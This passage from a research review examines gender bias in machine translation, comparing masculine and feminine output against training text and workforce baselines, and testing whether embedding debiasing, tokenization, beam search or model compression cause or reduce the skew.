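Murillo and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, comparing how well systems translated masculine and feminine versions of the same Spanish sentences into Basque. Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Three systems translated generic masculines such as "los parisinos" (Parisians) better than the feminine versions, perhaps because the masculine plural appeared more often in their training data.

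Across these tests, the masculine default is stronger than the effect of stereotypes, and it is most consistent for male-typed and balanced jobs. Stereotypes mainly determine which female-typed jobs are exceptions, and nurse is the most reliable exception. Systems that fall back on the most common form in their training text would produce roughly this pattern, while the generic masculine alone can't explain the exception for nurses. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 all date from 2025, so the balance may be different in the models that have since replaced them.

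### Ordinary sentences

Sentences about quarrelling janitors and bakers can reveal a problem but not how often it occurs. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, used more natural English sentences from a collection made for testing speech translation. A linguist marked each mention of a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then marked the gender of the corresponding words in Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART.

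| English → Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine → masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Feminine → feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Masculine → feminine (error) | 0 | 2 |
| Feminine → masculine (error) | 8 | 25 |
| Ambiguous → masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous → feminine | 35 | 29 |

Where the English made clear that a person was a woman and the Italian marked gender, TowerInstruct used the masculine for 7% of the women and mBART for 22%. On WinoMT, both models failed to produce the feminine about half of the time. Many cues in ordinary text are probably easier, such as a sentence that begins with "Women" and continues with "we". The Italian words also included many adjectives and participles, which don't carry the stereotypes that job titles do.

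Choices without a cue were much more common than errors. Each model made 250 choices without a cue, of which 86% of TowerInstruct's and 88% of mBART's were masculine. TowerInstruct made 215 masculine choices without a cue, compared with eight masculine errors. At least for these two models, most of the masculine forms not prompted by a cue would remain even if the systems followed every cue. Some of these forms are generic masculines, which Rescigno and colleagues deliberately counted as masculine. They also relied on a single annotator.

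The examples also show that a system can change the gender it uses for the same person within a sentence. One sentence concerns women who had to leave work "once they got married, because the husbands wouldn't let them work". Both models translated "married" with the feminine "sposate" but "them" with the masculine "li". In another, somebody tells a person of unknown gender, "you're still dry, you're just being nice". TowerInstruct used the feminine "asciutta" for "dry" and the masculine "bravo" for "nice".

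## Whether translations are more skewed than the training text or the workforce

When the source text gave no gender cue, 86% of TowerInstruct's choices were masculine. This is amplification only if the masculine share is lower in the training text or workforce used as the baseline. If 90% of the matching choices in its training text were masculine, for example, the system would have reduced the skew.

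### A definition from image labelling

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, defined amplification for programs that label photographs. Their programs identified what people were doing, or which objects appeared with them, and whether the people were men or women. For each activity, the researchers calculated a bias score:

b(cooking, woman) = images of women cooking / (images of women cooking + images of men cooking)

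They calculated it once from the human labels in the training images and once from the program's labels for new images. If women were already the majority in the training images, then

amplification = b in the program's output − b in the training images

For activities with more men, the formula uses the men's share instead. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the output, an amplification of 18 percentage points. For serving food or drink, the women's share rose from 60% to 88%.

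Those examples are extreme. The average amplification was 5 points across 212 activities and 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object, and only 46% of the activities showed any. The average rose to 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people. A translation system that defaults to each noun's most common form should instead amplify the skew most for nouns that are only slightly skewed. Photographs may therefore be a poor guide to translation, perhaps because a photograph usually shows the person, while a sentence often doesn't specify the person's gender.

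The definition also assumes that the new images have the same mix of people as the training images. If they contained more women cooking, a perfectly accurate program would appear to amplify the skew. Applying the definition to translation therefore requires both the system's training text and test sentences that resemble it. WinoMT doesn't qualify, since half of its pronouns are feminine by design.

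Comparing output with training text also separates amplification from faults in the text. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (2021) distinguishes over-amplification from selection bias and label bias. Selection bias arises when the training sentences differ from those that users submit. Label bias arises when the training translations mostly use one gender for gender-neutral sentences, or get the gender wrong. Label bias is already in the training text, so it doesn't count as amplification.

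### Compared with the training text

Ondoño-Soler and Forcada took their test sentences from the training text itself. They tested the English–Spanish version of OPUS-MT, whose 154 million training sentence pairs are public. They searched the English side for phrases like "worked as a", listed the occupations that followed, and matched each one with Spanish nouns that have a masculine and a feminine form. After several rounds of filtering, they had 88 pairs of English and Spanish nouns, with 300 to 1,000 sentences for each.

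They counted the masculine and feminine forms in the existing Spanish translations, had OPUS-MT translate the English sentences again, and counted the forms in its output. In 85 of the 88 pairs, the gender that was more common in the existing translations had an even larger share in the OPUS-MT output. The table shows some of the results, with the three exceptions in the last rows.

| English noun | Spanish forms | Feminine in training text | Feminine in output | Outputs counted |
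|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | maestra, maestro | 11% | 5% | 821 |
| bartender | camarera, camarero | 12% | 3% | 690 |
| cook | cocinera, cocinero | 21% | 14% | 876 |
| choreographer | coreógrafa, coreógrafo | 27% | 21% | 993 |
| nurse | enfermera, enfermero | 63% | 68% | 979 |
| dancer (flamenco) | bailaora, bailaor | 59% | 80% | 45 |
| curator | conservadora, conservador | 18% | 0% | 16 |
| trainer | capacitadora, capacitador | 7% | 0% | 4 |
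| hairdresser | peluquera, peluquero | 29% | 31% | 857 |
| curator | comisaria, comisario | 28% | 30% | 215 |
| student | alumna, alumno | 4% | 5% | 77 |

Some rows are based on very few outputs because the system usually produced a different Spanish noun. The training translations used "capacitadora" or "capacitador" for "trainer" 988 times, but the system used them only four times. If the feminine share had stayed at 7%, there would still be about a 74% chance that none of the four outputs was feminine, so the drop to 0% is not evidence of amplification.

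The paper also understates its sampling error. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada give the standard deviation of a share p measured on m sentences as

√(p(1 − p) / m)

The standard error of a proportion p is largest when p is one half. At that value it is 2.9 percentage points for 300 sentences and 1.6 for 1,000, twice the reported 1.4 and 0.8. All three exceptions are changes of one or two points, small enough to be chance. The drops for "teacher" and "bartender" are much too large to be chance, and the rise for "nurse" is probably real too.

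The strongest evidence is that 85 of the 88 pairs changed in the same direction, which would be practically impossible if each pair had been equally likely to go either way. A few pairs share an English noun, such as "curator", but not enough to change this conclusion.

Most of the changes were modest. The published results cover 16 pairs, apparently including every pair in which a feminine minority shrank by more than five percentage points, so the other 72 probably changed less. But a small drop can be large relative to a rare form's share. The share of "maestra" fell by six points, half its original level.

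The increase in skew from the training text to the translations fits a system that falls back on the most common form when a sentence lacks a usable cue. The generic masculine can't explain the increase, because generic masculines count in both the training text and the output. On that assumption about fallback, OPUS-MT behaved as if about half of the "teacher" sentences contained a usable gender cue. The equivalent figure for the choice between "maestro" and "profesor" was 92%, so the system was much worse at recovering the gender than the noun.

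Ondoño-Soler and Forcada regard their result as a lower bound, since the system was trained on these sentences and should distort new ones more. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The baseline may contain some amplification too, because at least one of the Spanish translations in the training text looks machine-made.

### Is there a replication?

No study repeats this comparison for another text translation system, but three come close.

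Vanmassenhove (2024), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, describes the same pattern in French, though for a single noun, "president". The feminine plural "présidentes" was the rarest form in the training text. It was even rarer in the output, and some systems never produced it. Vanmassenhove links this to a general loss of variety, in which common word forms become more frequent in the output than in the training text and rare ones become less frequent. Feminine forms become less frequent because they are usually the rarer ones.

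Iluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, counted masculine and feminine job titles in about a million sentences from the collection OPUS-MT was trained on. They also scored the system's translations of WinoMT into German, Spanish and Hebrew. The more often a masculine or feminine form occurred in the text, the more accurately the system used it. Skewed text therefore affects translations even when a pronoun settles the gender. But the study compares frequency with accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the output is more skewed than the text.

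The study closest to this question is *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), which tested systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. The researchers looked at words that describe the speaker, as in "I have become a student", where Italian uses "diventata" for a woman and "diventato" for a man. The English words don't specify the speaker's gender, but the voice offers a clue. The systems had trained on a single public collection, so the researchers could check how often each word was masculine in the training data.

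The table shows the results for the more accurate of the two kinds of system. The middle column follows from the published counts.

| Target language | Average masculine share in training text | Masculine share in output | Feminine outputs that were the rarer form in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68% | 55% | 88% |
| French | 71% | 57% | 86% |
| Italian | 68% | 57% | 92% |

The system's output was less masculine than its training text. When it used a feminine form, the masculine form was nearly always more common in the training text, so the system wasn't just choosing the most common form of each word.

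This doesn't contradict the OPUS-MT result, because the test speakers were not a sample of the training speakers. The system got 77% to 81% of feminine words right and 91% to 94% of masculine ones. These figures imply that about 48% of the Spanish words should have been masculine, compared with 55% in the output. The translations therefore had a smaller share of masculine words than the training text, but a larger share than the speakers' genders required. The other kind of system was much worse at using the voice and got at most half of the feminine words right.

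Outsiders usually can't compare the output of the large language models that now lead translation with their training text. Conti and colleagues chose older systems because newer ones typically train on huge datasets that their developers don't release. "Amplification" can also refer to changes in a system itself. *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) found that making systems faster increased their gender errors.

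### Compared with the workforce, in English

Many studies use labour statistics as the baseline because they are public. In the best-known one, Prates and colleagues put 1,019 occupations from American labour statistics into sentences like "he/she is an engineer" in 12 languages whose pronouns don't show gender. In April 2018, Google Translate used "she" in 11.8% of its translations of these sentences, "he" in 58.9% and a neutral pronoun in 15.9%. The researchers couldn't identify a pronoun in the rest. Women made up 35.9% of workers on average across the same occupations.

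The 11.8% share of "she" in the translations is not quite comparable with women's 35.9% share of the workforce, because the labour statistics have no neutral category. Among translations that use "he" or "she", 17% use "she", which is still less than half of women's share of the workforce.

The average also hides large differences between source languages. The last column of this table leaves out neutral and unidentified pronouns.

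| Source language | "She" | "He" | "She" as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 34.4% | 56.6% | 38% |
| Hungarian | 34.3% | 58.3% | 37% |
| Estonian | 17.4% | 72.2% | 19% |
| Turkish | 2.7% | 62.8% | 4% |
| Malay | 3.8% | 88.4% | 4% |
| All 12 languages | 11.8% | 58.9% | 17% |

Google Translate used "she" about as often as expected from the American workforce when translating from Finnish and Hungarian, so by this measure it didn't amplify the workforce's skew. It almost never used "she" when translating the same occupations from Turkish and Malay, so much of the difference must come from how the system handled each language.

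Translations can match the total for "she" and still use it for the wrong occupations. Farkas and Németh checked this for Hungarian in April 2020 with 742 occupations. By then Google Translate was starting to offer both "he" and "she" for single Hungarian sentences, so they used its document feature, which still gave only one version.

They point out that a system that always gives the same translation can't match a workforce of 60% women and 40% men. It has to use either "she" or "he". They therefore compare it with an "optimal" translator that always uses the majority's pronoun:

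B = (E_t − E_o) / E_o

Here E_t is the percentage of workers whom the system's pronoun doesn't fit, and E_o is the same percentage for the optimal translator. If 60% of the workers in an occupation are women, "she" doesn't fit the 40% who are men, so E_o is 40. If the system also uses "she", B is 0. If it uses "he", the pronoun doesn't fit the 60% who are women, so E_t is 60 and B is (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5.

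This score is a poor measure of amplification, although Farkas and Németh define bias as the amplification of existing segregation. Their optimal translator represents an occupation with 60% women as 100% women and still scores 0. By Zhao and colleagues' definition, that is an amplification of 40 points. The score also depends heavily on how lopsided an occupation is. Among occupations with the wrong pronoun, the median score was 1.01, which corresponds to a workforce about two thirds one gender. The highest was 173, for an occupation with about 0.6% of workers from the minority gender.

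Farkas and Németh used three baselines: the 2011 Hungarian census, American labour statistics from the same year, and a survey in which 1,000 Hungarians rated how masculine or feminine 100 occupations seemed.

| Baseline | Occupations with the wrong pronoun | Female-majority occupations given "he" | Male-majority occupations given "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian workforce | 35% | 67% | 14% |
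| American workforce | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian opinion | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

In the last row, "majority" refers to how people rated the occupation, not to who works in it.

Google Translate used "he" for two thirds of the occupations in which most Hungarian workers are women, including statistician, where women make up 73%. This is a masculine default that overrides the existing division of labour, since a system that exaggerated that division would use "she" for all of these occupations. The same translations look worse against American workforce figures than against Hungarian ones, and the text behind a Hungarian–English system could reflect either society.

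Both studies tested translation into English, where usually only the pronoun shows gender. "They" is available, but systems rarely use it. In *Translate With Care* (2025), Google Translate used "he" in 75% and "she" in 19% of the cases where choosing either one would show a bias, and GPT-4 chose a neutral pronoun in only 2.5%. In Spanish or Greek, the article and often the noun need a gender too, so results for English may not apply.

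### Compared with the workforce and an equal split, in French and Greek

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used grammatical gender languages and covered far more occupations than most tests do. Their 9,805 English texts represent all 436 groups in an international classification of occupations, with about 22 texts for each. Their measure, GRAPE, is the relative difference between a system's output and a baseline:

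GRAPE = (p − p_ref) / p_ref

Here p is the share of translations that use a given gender, and p_ref is that gender's share in the baseline. A score of 0 means the two shares match, 1 means p is twice p_ref, and −1 means the system never uses that gender.

As an invented example, suppose a system makes electricians masculine in 90% of its translations, 85% of the electricians in its training text are masculine, and 95% of working electricians are men. Measured against the workforce, the masculine score is (0.90 − 0.95) / 0.95 = −0.05.

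| Baseline | Masculine share in baseline | GRAPE, masculine | GRAPE, feminine | Amplified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 85% | 0.06 | −0.33 | Yes |
| Workforce | 95% | −0.05 | 1.00 | No |
| Equal split | 50% | 0.80 | −0.80 | Yes |

The same translations are more skewed than the training text but less skewed than the workforce. The second row also shows why GRAPE scores are hard to compare across occupations. Both scores describe a gap of five percentage points, but the feminine score is 20 times as large because so few of the workers are women.

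Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used two baselines, an equal split and the actual workforce, which they measured with labour statistics for France and Greece from 2011 to 2023. The table gives the masculine scores. The masculine share, p, can be calculated from the equal-split score as p = (1 + GRAPE) / 2.

| System | French: masculine share | French: equal split | French: workforce | Greek: masculine share | Greek: equal split | Greek: workforce |
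|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (600M) | 96% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 96% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| NLLB-200 (1.3B) | 83% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 79% | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| M2M100 | 97% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 98% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| EuroLLM | 93% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 89% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Google Translate | 96% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 99% | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 | 94% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.67 |

In both languages, the translations from all six systems were more heavily masculine than both the training text and the workforce. In French, most of the systems used masculine forms nearly twice as often as expected from the labour statistics.

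However, the workforce scores may be too high. The baselines, calculated back from the table, are about 51% men for France and 57% for Greece. These look like figures for the whole workforce, in which large occupations count for more than small ones. The test texts give every occupation about the same weight, and an equally weighted average can be much more masculine. In the American data that Prates and colleagues used, that average was 64% men. With that baseline, Google Translate's French score would fall from 0.89 to 0.50. All six systems would still be more masculine than the workforce, but by a smaller margin.

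The texts are also artificial. The researchers searched more than 250,000 real texts but found suitable sentences for only 43 of the 436 groups, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the texts, and experts removed unsuitable ones. The same model identified the gender of each occupation in the translations, although Claude 3.5 was also one of the systems being tested. In a separate check, the model correctly identified both the occupation and its gender in at least 98% of cases, so labelling errors can't explain scores this high.

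### Exaggerating the workforce or reversing it

Results for single occupations are more extreme than the averages. On average, the systems used one gender in more than 80% of the texts for 374 of the 436 groups, and in every text for 293 of them. Each gender appeared in between 30% and 70% of the texts for only about 30 groups. Few occupations are so dominated by one gender in reality. The gender rarely changed with the type of text, which ranged from news reports to short conversations.

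The larger NLLB-200 model was an exception, with an even mix for more than 90 groups in each language. It also produced the least masculine translations overall, so systems can differ considerably even when they translate the same texts.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also sorted occupations by American ratings from 1975 of how masculine or feminine they seemed. The systems used masculine forms 88% to nearly 100% of the time for stereotypically masculine occupations, 84% to nearly 100% for neutral ones, and 39% to 73% for stereotypically feminine ones. The last range probably reflects a mix of occupations almost always translated as feminine, such as midwife, and others almost always translated as masculine, rather than an even split within each occupation.

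Most of the systems made administrative and specialised secretaries masculine in more than 80% of their French translations, although women held more than 90% of these jobs in France in 2023. A masculine default exaggerates the existing majority of men among miners and house builders, but it replaces the majority of women among secretaries with a majority of men. Both effects raise the overall masculine score, so that score alone is not enough to tell whether a system makes jobs look more divided by gender than they are.

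Murillo and colleagues also applied GRAPE to their translations from Basque, using July 2025 employment data for the Basque Country as the baseline. They found moderate alignment between the translations and the workforce.

Translations seem to follow stereotypes slightly more closely than they follow the workforce. Across the 100 occupations in Farkas and Németh's survey, Google Translate's pronoun conflicted with public opinion in 20% of cases and with the Hungarian census in 30%. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compared the feminine share of each system's translations with the 1975 ratings and with the share of women in the workforce. For Claude 3.5 in French, the correlation was 0.69 with the ratings and 0.63 with the workforce. For Google Translate, it was 0.42 and 0.36.

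The 1975 ratings had the higher correlation in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and language, and the two correlations were equal in the other. But the differences were small, and the comparison covered only 59 groups of occupations. The closer match with the ratings could mean that the systems reflect old stereotypes, or that much of their training text does.

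## Whether the embeddings are the cause

For 85 of 88 noun pairs, OPUS-MT used the majority gender more often than its training text did, but counting gendered forms can't show which part of the system widened the gap. The cause may be the embeddings, the layers above them, the way the model learns, or the decoding step that turns probabilities into text.

Finding that the embedding of "nurse" leans feminine is weak evidence that embeddings cause stereotyped translations. The input and output embeddings both help determine the log-odds of "El" over "La", so nearly every gender preference passes through them, whatever its origin. A system also needs gender information in its embeddings to translate "the queen" as "la reina".

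A better test is to change the embeddings and see whether the translation changes. If the embedding of "nurse" loses its feminine association and the system still writes "la enfermera", some other part of the system must carry the stereotype. If the translation changes, the embeddings did carry it, although they may only have passed on what was in the training text.

### Training with corrected embeddings

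Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) ran the first such experiment, on translation from English into Spanish, in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*. A translation model normally learns its embedding table from scratch. They instead started the model with embeddings already learned from the same 16.6 million sentence pairs and let training adjust them.

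They compared three kinds of embeddings. The first were uncorrected GloVe embeddings. The second were GloVe embeddings corrected with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, now known as Hard-Debiasing. The third came from GN-GloVe, a variant of GloVe that confines gender to certain numbers in each embedding. They used each kind in the encoder, the decoder, and both.

The test sentences followed the pattern "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk." The researchers varied the occupation and replaced "her" with "him", "Mary" or "John". Every system correctly wrote "amigo" in at least 99.9% of the sentences about men. The table shows how often each system correctly wrote "amiga" in the sentences about women.

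| Starting embeddings | Where | "her" | "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (learned from scratch) | – | 99.8% | 69.5% |
| GloVe | Encoder | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| GloVe | Decoder | 95.0% | 4.0% |
| GloVe | Both | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| Hard-Debiased GloVe | Encoder | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Hard-Debiased GloVe | Decoder | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard-Debiased GloVe | Both | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GN-GloVe | Encoder | 100.0% | 7.7% |
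| GN-GloVe | Decoder | 97.2% | 51.8% |
| GN-GloVe | Both | 99.6% | 56.4% |

With Hard-Debiased embeddings on both sides, the score for "Mary" rose from 69.5% to 100%. But uncorrected GloVe embeddings on both sides raised it to 90%, so about two thirds of the gain came from using ready-made embeddings rather than from debiasing them. With "her", the ordinary system had almost no errors to correct.

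The other results in the table are inconsistent. Hard-Debiased embeddings in the decoder alone produced no "amiga" for Mary, and GN-GloVe in both the encoder and decoder did worse than the ordinary system. If gender in the embeddings had caused the errors, removing or confining it should have helped more consistently. The paper gives one score per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance in a single training run. One published example also contradicts the scores, because the system with Hard-Debiased embeddings in its encoder wrote "mi amigo" for a female refrigeration mechanic despite reportedly getting "her" right 100.0% of the time.

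Training continued to adjust the embeddings, so the skewed text could have put back some of the gender information that the correction had removed. Every sentence in the test also contains a gender cue, such as "her" or "Mary", so the test measures whether a system connects that cue to "my friend". It doesn't show what a system does when there is no cue, as in "The doctor finished early".

### Removing gender from a finished system

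Hard-Debiasing may also remove too little. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that it mostly hides gender, because the distances between supposedly neutral words still reveal it. An invented example with two numbers per word shows how this can happen. The first number is the word's value along the gender direction, which the correction sets to zero. The example omits the rescaling step.

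| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| receptionist | (−0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| engineer | (0.5, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |
| mechanic | (0.6, −0.4) | (0, −0.4) |

"Nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", and the sign of the second number still separates the two groups. The later layers of a translation model could use that number instead.

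Two newer methods are more thorough. INLP trains a simple linear classifier to guess gender from the embeddings, removes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats the process with a new classifier. LEACE looks for the smallest change that makes gender undetectable to any linear classifier. If x is an embedding, z its gender label and P the transformation, it solves

minimise the average of ‖Px − x‖², subject to Cov(Px, z) = 0

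With two gender labels, a covariance of zero means that both groups have the same average for every number. In the example, LEACE would therefore make the groups' averages equal for the second number as well as the first.

*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) applied Hard-Debiasing, INLP and LEACE to OPUS-MT after training, so the system could not relearn what they removed. Each test changed one set of embeddings: the encoder's input, the decoder's input, or the decoder's output, which is used to score the candidate words. The paper measured how often the system gave people the right gender in 1,584 counter-stereotyped sentences from WinoMT, the test in which a pronoun determines the correct gender. Without debiasing, the average for German, Hebrew and Russian was 48.1%. The table shows the average for each method and set of embeddings.

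| Method | Encoder's input | Decoder's input | Decoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-Debiasing | 49.6% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| INLP | 43.2% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| LEACE | 43.4% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

The results for the encoder's input are the most relevant to the popular explanation, because English "nurse" and "engineer" enter the system there. Hard-Debiasing raised accuracy there by 1.5 points, while the more thorough methods lowered it by almost five. If stereotyped input embeddings were the main problem, removing more gender from them should have helped more. However, the encoder was trained with the original embeddings, so a larger change may also have damaged useful information.

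The researchers also varied which embeddings they changed. Changing the embedding of every token produced garbled translations. Changing only the embeddings of job titles worked better, especially for titles that the system represents as a single token.

| | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 57.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% |
| All job titles | 60.9% | 48.3% | 41.0% |
| Single-token job titles | 61.9% | 48.4% | 41.2% |
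| Share of job titles that are single tokens | 83% | 65% | 59% |

Each score in the second and third rows comes from the best combination of method and embedding table for that language. Even so, the gain was 4.2 points in German, 2.8 in Hebrew and 0.2 in Russian. The researchers link the small gain in Russian to its complex word forms, which leave fewer job titles as single tokens.

The two sets of results are inconsistent. The best scores for the three languages average 50.5%, but LEACE is reported to average 53.8% across the same languages, and INLP 50.7%. No single method can average more than the best scores do. Unless the two tables measure different things, at least one contains an error, and the true gain from LEACE is uncertain.

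A manual check in Hebrew found that 1,400 of the 1,584 translations were identical before and after Hard-Debiasing of the encoder's input. Of the 184 that changed, 32% gained the correct gender and 3% lost it. The gains amount to about 59 corrections, or roughly one in fifteen of the original errors.

Some of the other changes affected people whose gender the English leaves open. In "The salesperson talked to the auditor because she was worried about the audit", the researchers take "she" to be the salesperson, and the correction changed the auditor from a man to a woman. So the embeddings can affect the choice of gender when the sentence gives no cue, although the researchers didn't measure how often. They also didn't compare the output with the training text, which they would need to do to show that embeddings amplify its skew.

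### How often a word appears and how it splits

Feminine job titles may have another disadvantage, because systems tend to split them into more tokens. If "doctor" is one token and "doctora" is two, the system must predict two tokens correctly in a row to produce the feminine form. Iluz and colleagues tested whether this makes feminine forms harder to produce, using OPUS-MT and the titles of 40 occupations in German, Spanish and Hebrew.

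When the form that matched the stereotype had fewer tokens than the other form, the system also tended to translate it more accurately, with moderate correlations between −0.37 and −0.41. But word frequency could explain both the token counts and the accuracy. The tokenizer learns from similar text, so it splits rare words more often, and rare words are also harder to translate. In the German sample, masculine job titles were almost ten times as common as feminine ones.

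The researchers therefore asked whether the number of tokens still mattered among words that were about equally common:

accuracy ⊥ number of tokens | frequency

Under this hypothesis, once the frequency of a form is known, the number of tokens gives no further information about accuracy. The test found no evidence against the hypothesis in any of the three languages. It covered only 40 occupations, so it could have missed a small effect of token count, but frequency was clearly the stronger influence.

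They also tested this by freezing everything in the system except the embeddings and training those for about ten minutes on sentences like "He is the doctor" and "She is the doctor", with equal numbers of each. This made the system more accurate and narrowed the gap between men and women (ΔG), with little effect on general quality. But the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped cases (ΔS) widened in German and Spanish and narrowed only slightly in Hebrew.

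In a second version, they also added every job title to the vocabulary as a single token. For German and Spanish, the two gaps again moved in opposite directions.

| Target language | ΔG before | ΔG after | ΔS before | ΔS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 9.6 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 21.7 |
| Spanish | 16.4 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 18.2 |
| Hebrew | 12.3 | 10.4 | 40.4 | 40.7 |

Preventing the splits added little to the improvement from balanced data, and general translation quality fell. In German, accuracy rose from 62.2% with the original system to 67.8%.

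Changing the embeddings alone nearly closed the gap between men and women in German, which is the best evidence that embeddings matter. But this evidence is about the masculine default, not stereotypes, which became stronger even though the new sentences paired every job equally with "he" and "she". Perhaps the system began to use feminine forms more often, but mainly for jobs that its frozen layers already connected with women.

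### Embedding scores and actual behaviour

Researchers call bias in a model's internal numbers intrinsic and bias in its output extrinsic. Many have corrected embeddings on the assumption that reducing intrinsic bias also reduces extrinsic bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that they knew of no earlier study that had tested that assumption.

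Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues altered word embeddings to make some more stereotyped and others less, and measured the stereotyping with Caliskan and colleagues' association test. They then trained systems that used these embeddings, keeping the embeddings frozen, unlike Escudé Font and Costa-jussà. Some systems did coreference resolution in English, which includes working out whom a pronoun refers to. Others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of models, they found no reliable relationship between the association scores and how unequally the systems treated different groups.

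The clearest exception was coreference with word2vec embeddings, where the two measures had a moderate positive correlation. With fastText, which builds embeddings partly from pieces of words, the correlation disappeared. Translation systems also work with pieces of words, so the correlation may not hold for them either.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the two measures often concerned different stereotypes. One association test compared mathematics with the arts, for example, while the coreference test was about jobs such as doctor and secretary. When they measured the embeddings with the job titles from the coreference test, they found moderate to high correlations. For hate speech, they still found little or no correlation.

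Their objection matters because coreference is the task closest to translation. A system can't translate "The mechanic finished her shift" correctly unless it connects "her" with the mechanic. So embeddings may well predict some errors of this kind if researchers measure the right words, but neither study tested translation.

Results for language models also depend on how researchers measure bias. One study, using the same dataset for both, found that an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with extrinsic ones. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison with the intrinsic measure taken from a different dataset, r² was 0.025, so the intrinsic measure accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that an intrinsic score can change while behaviour stays the same.

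### Decoding

Decoding can amplify a skew without any change to the embeddings. When a system samples tokens at random, developers can use a setting called temperature (T) to adjust how strongly it favours the likelier ones. The model divides every score by T before calculating the probabilities, so the log-odds are divided by T too. If there are only two options and the log-odds are 0.6 at a temperature of 1, the likelier option has a probability of about 65%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the log-odds to 1.2 and raises that probability to about 77%.

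| Temperature | Log-odds | Masculine form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 92% |
| Close to 0 | Very large | Almost 100% |

Dedicated translation systems usually don't choose at random. Many use beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step and outputs the most probable complete one. This makes translations more accurate on average, but it also favours the more common option.

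*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with random sampling for German–English translation. When the human translation had "she", the system also produced "she" 35% of the time with sampling and 4% with beam search. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones more often than sampling did, and never the reverse.

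These figures exaggerate the effect of decoding. Beam search normally gives much better translations, so to compare the two methods at equal quality, the researchers used a fully trained sampling model and a beam-search model that had completed only a third of one pass through its training text. The beam-search model may have failed to produce "she" partly because it had learned less German.

Results from fully trained models are more convincing. In translation from German and French into English, beam search increased the share of masculine pronouns, which were more common in the training text. In translation into German, it increased the share of "sie", which was more common than "er" because it can mean "they" or "you" as well as "she". Beam search therefore favours the more common form rather than the masculine one, as the missing-context explanation predicts.

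Changing the search can also improve translations. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) made beam search keep candidates with different genders, then ranked the candidates using gender information from the source sentence. Accuracy on WinoMT rose strongly for three language pairs without retraining. The models could therefore already produce many of the correct forms, but ordinary beam search had discarded them or ranked them too low.

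### Faster and smaller systems

Companies often modify translation models to make them faster or cheaper to run. Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues tested how this affects gender choices in translations, using sentences like "That physician is a funny lady!", where "lady" can only refer to the physician. The table gives the percentage of job titles translated into German with the correct gender. BLEU measures how closely translations match a human version, so higher scores are better.

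| System | BLEU | Women, female-typed jobs | Women, male-typed jobs | Men, male-typed jobs | Men, female-typed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.2 | 57.5% | 31.6% | 74.2% | 52.3% |
| Always picks the likeliest next token | 26.7 | 51.5% | 29.7% | 73.5% | 54.0% |
| Numbers rounded to 8 bits | 26.1 | 50.5% | 24.6% | 71.3% | 46.8% |
| Several changes combined | 24.7 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 70.3% | 36.7% |

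The combined changes cut translation time by 80% and BLEU scores by 9%. Accuracy for women in stereotypically male jobs fell by more than half, while accuracy for men in these jobs fell by about 5%. In Spanish, accuracy for women in stereotypically male jobs fell from 41.7% to 29.5%.

Some of the changes involved training new models with a different structure, so their embeddings were different too. But rounding was applied to an already trained model, and by itself it reduced accuracy for women in male-typed jobs from 31.6% to 24.6%. Rounding barely changes any individual number, so it is unlikely to have created new stereotypes in the embeddings. More plausibly, small errors can tip the choice when the two genders have similar probabilities.

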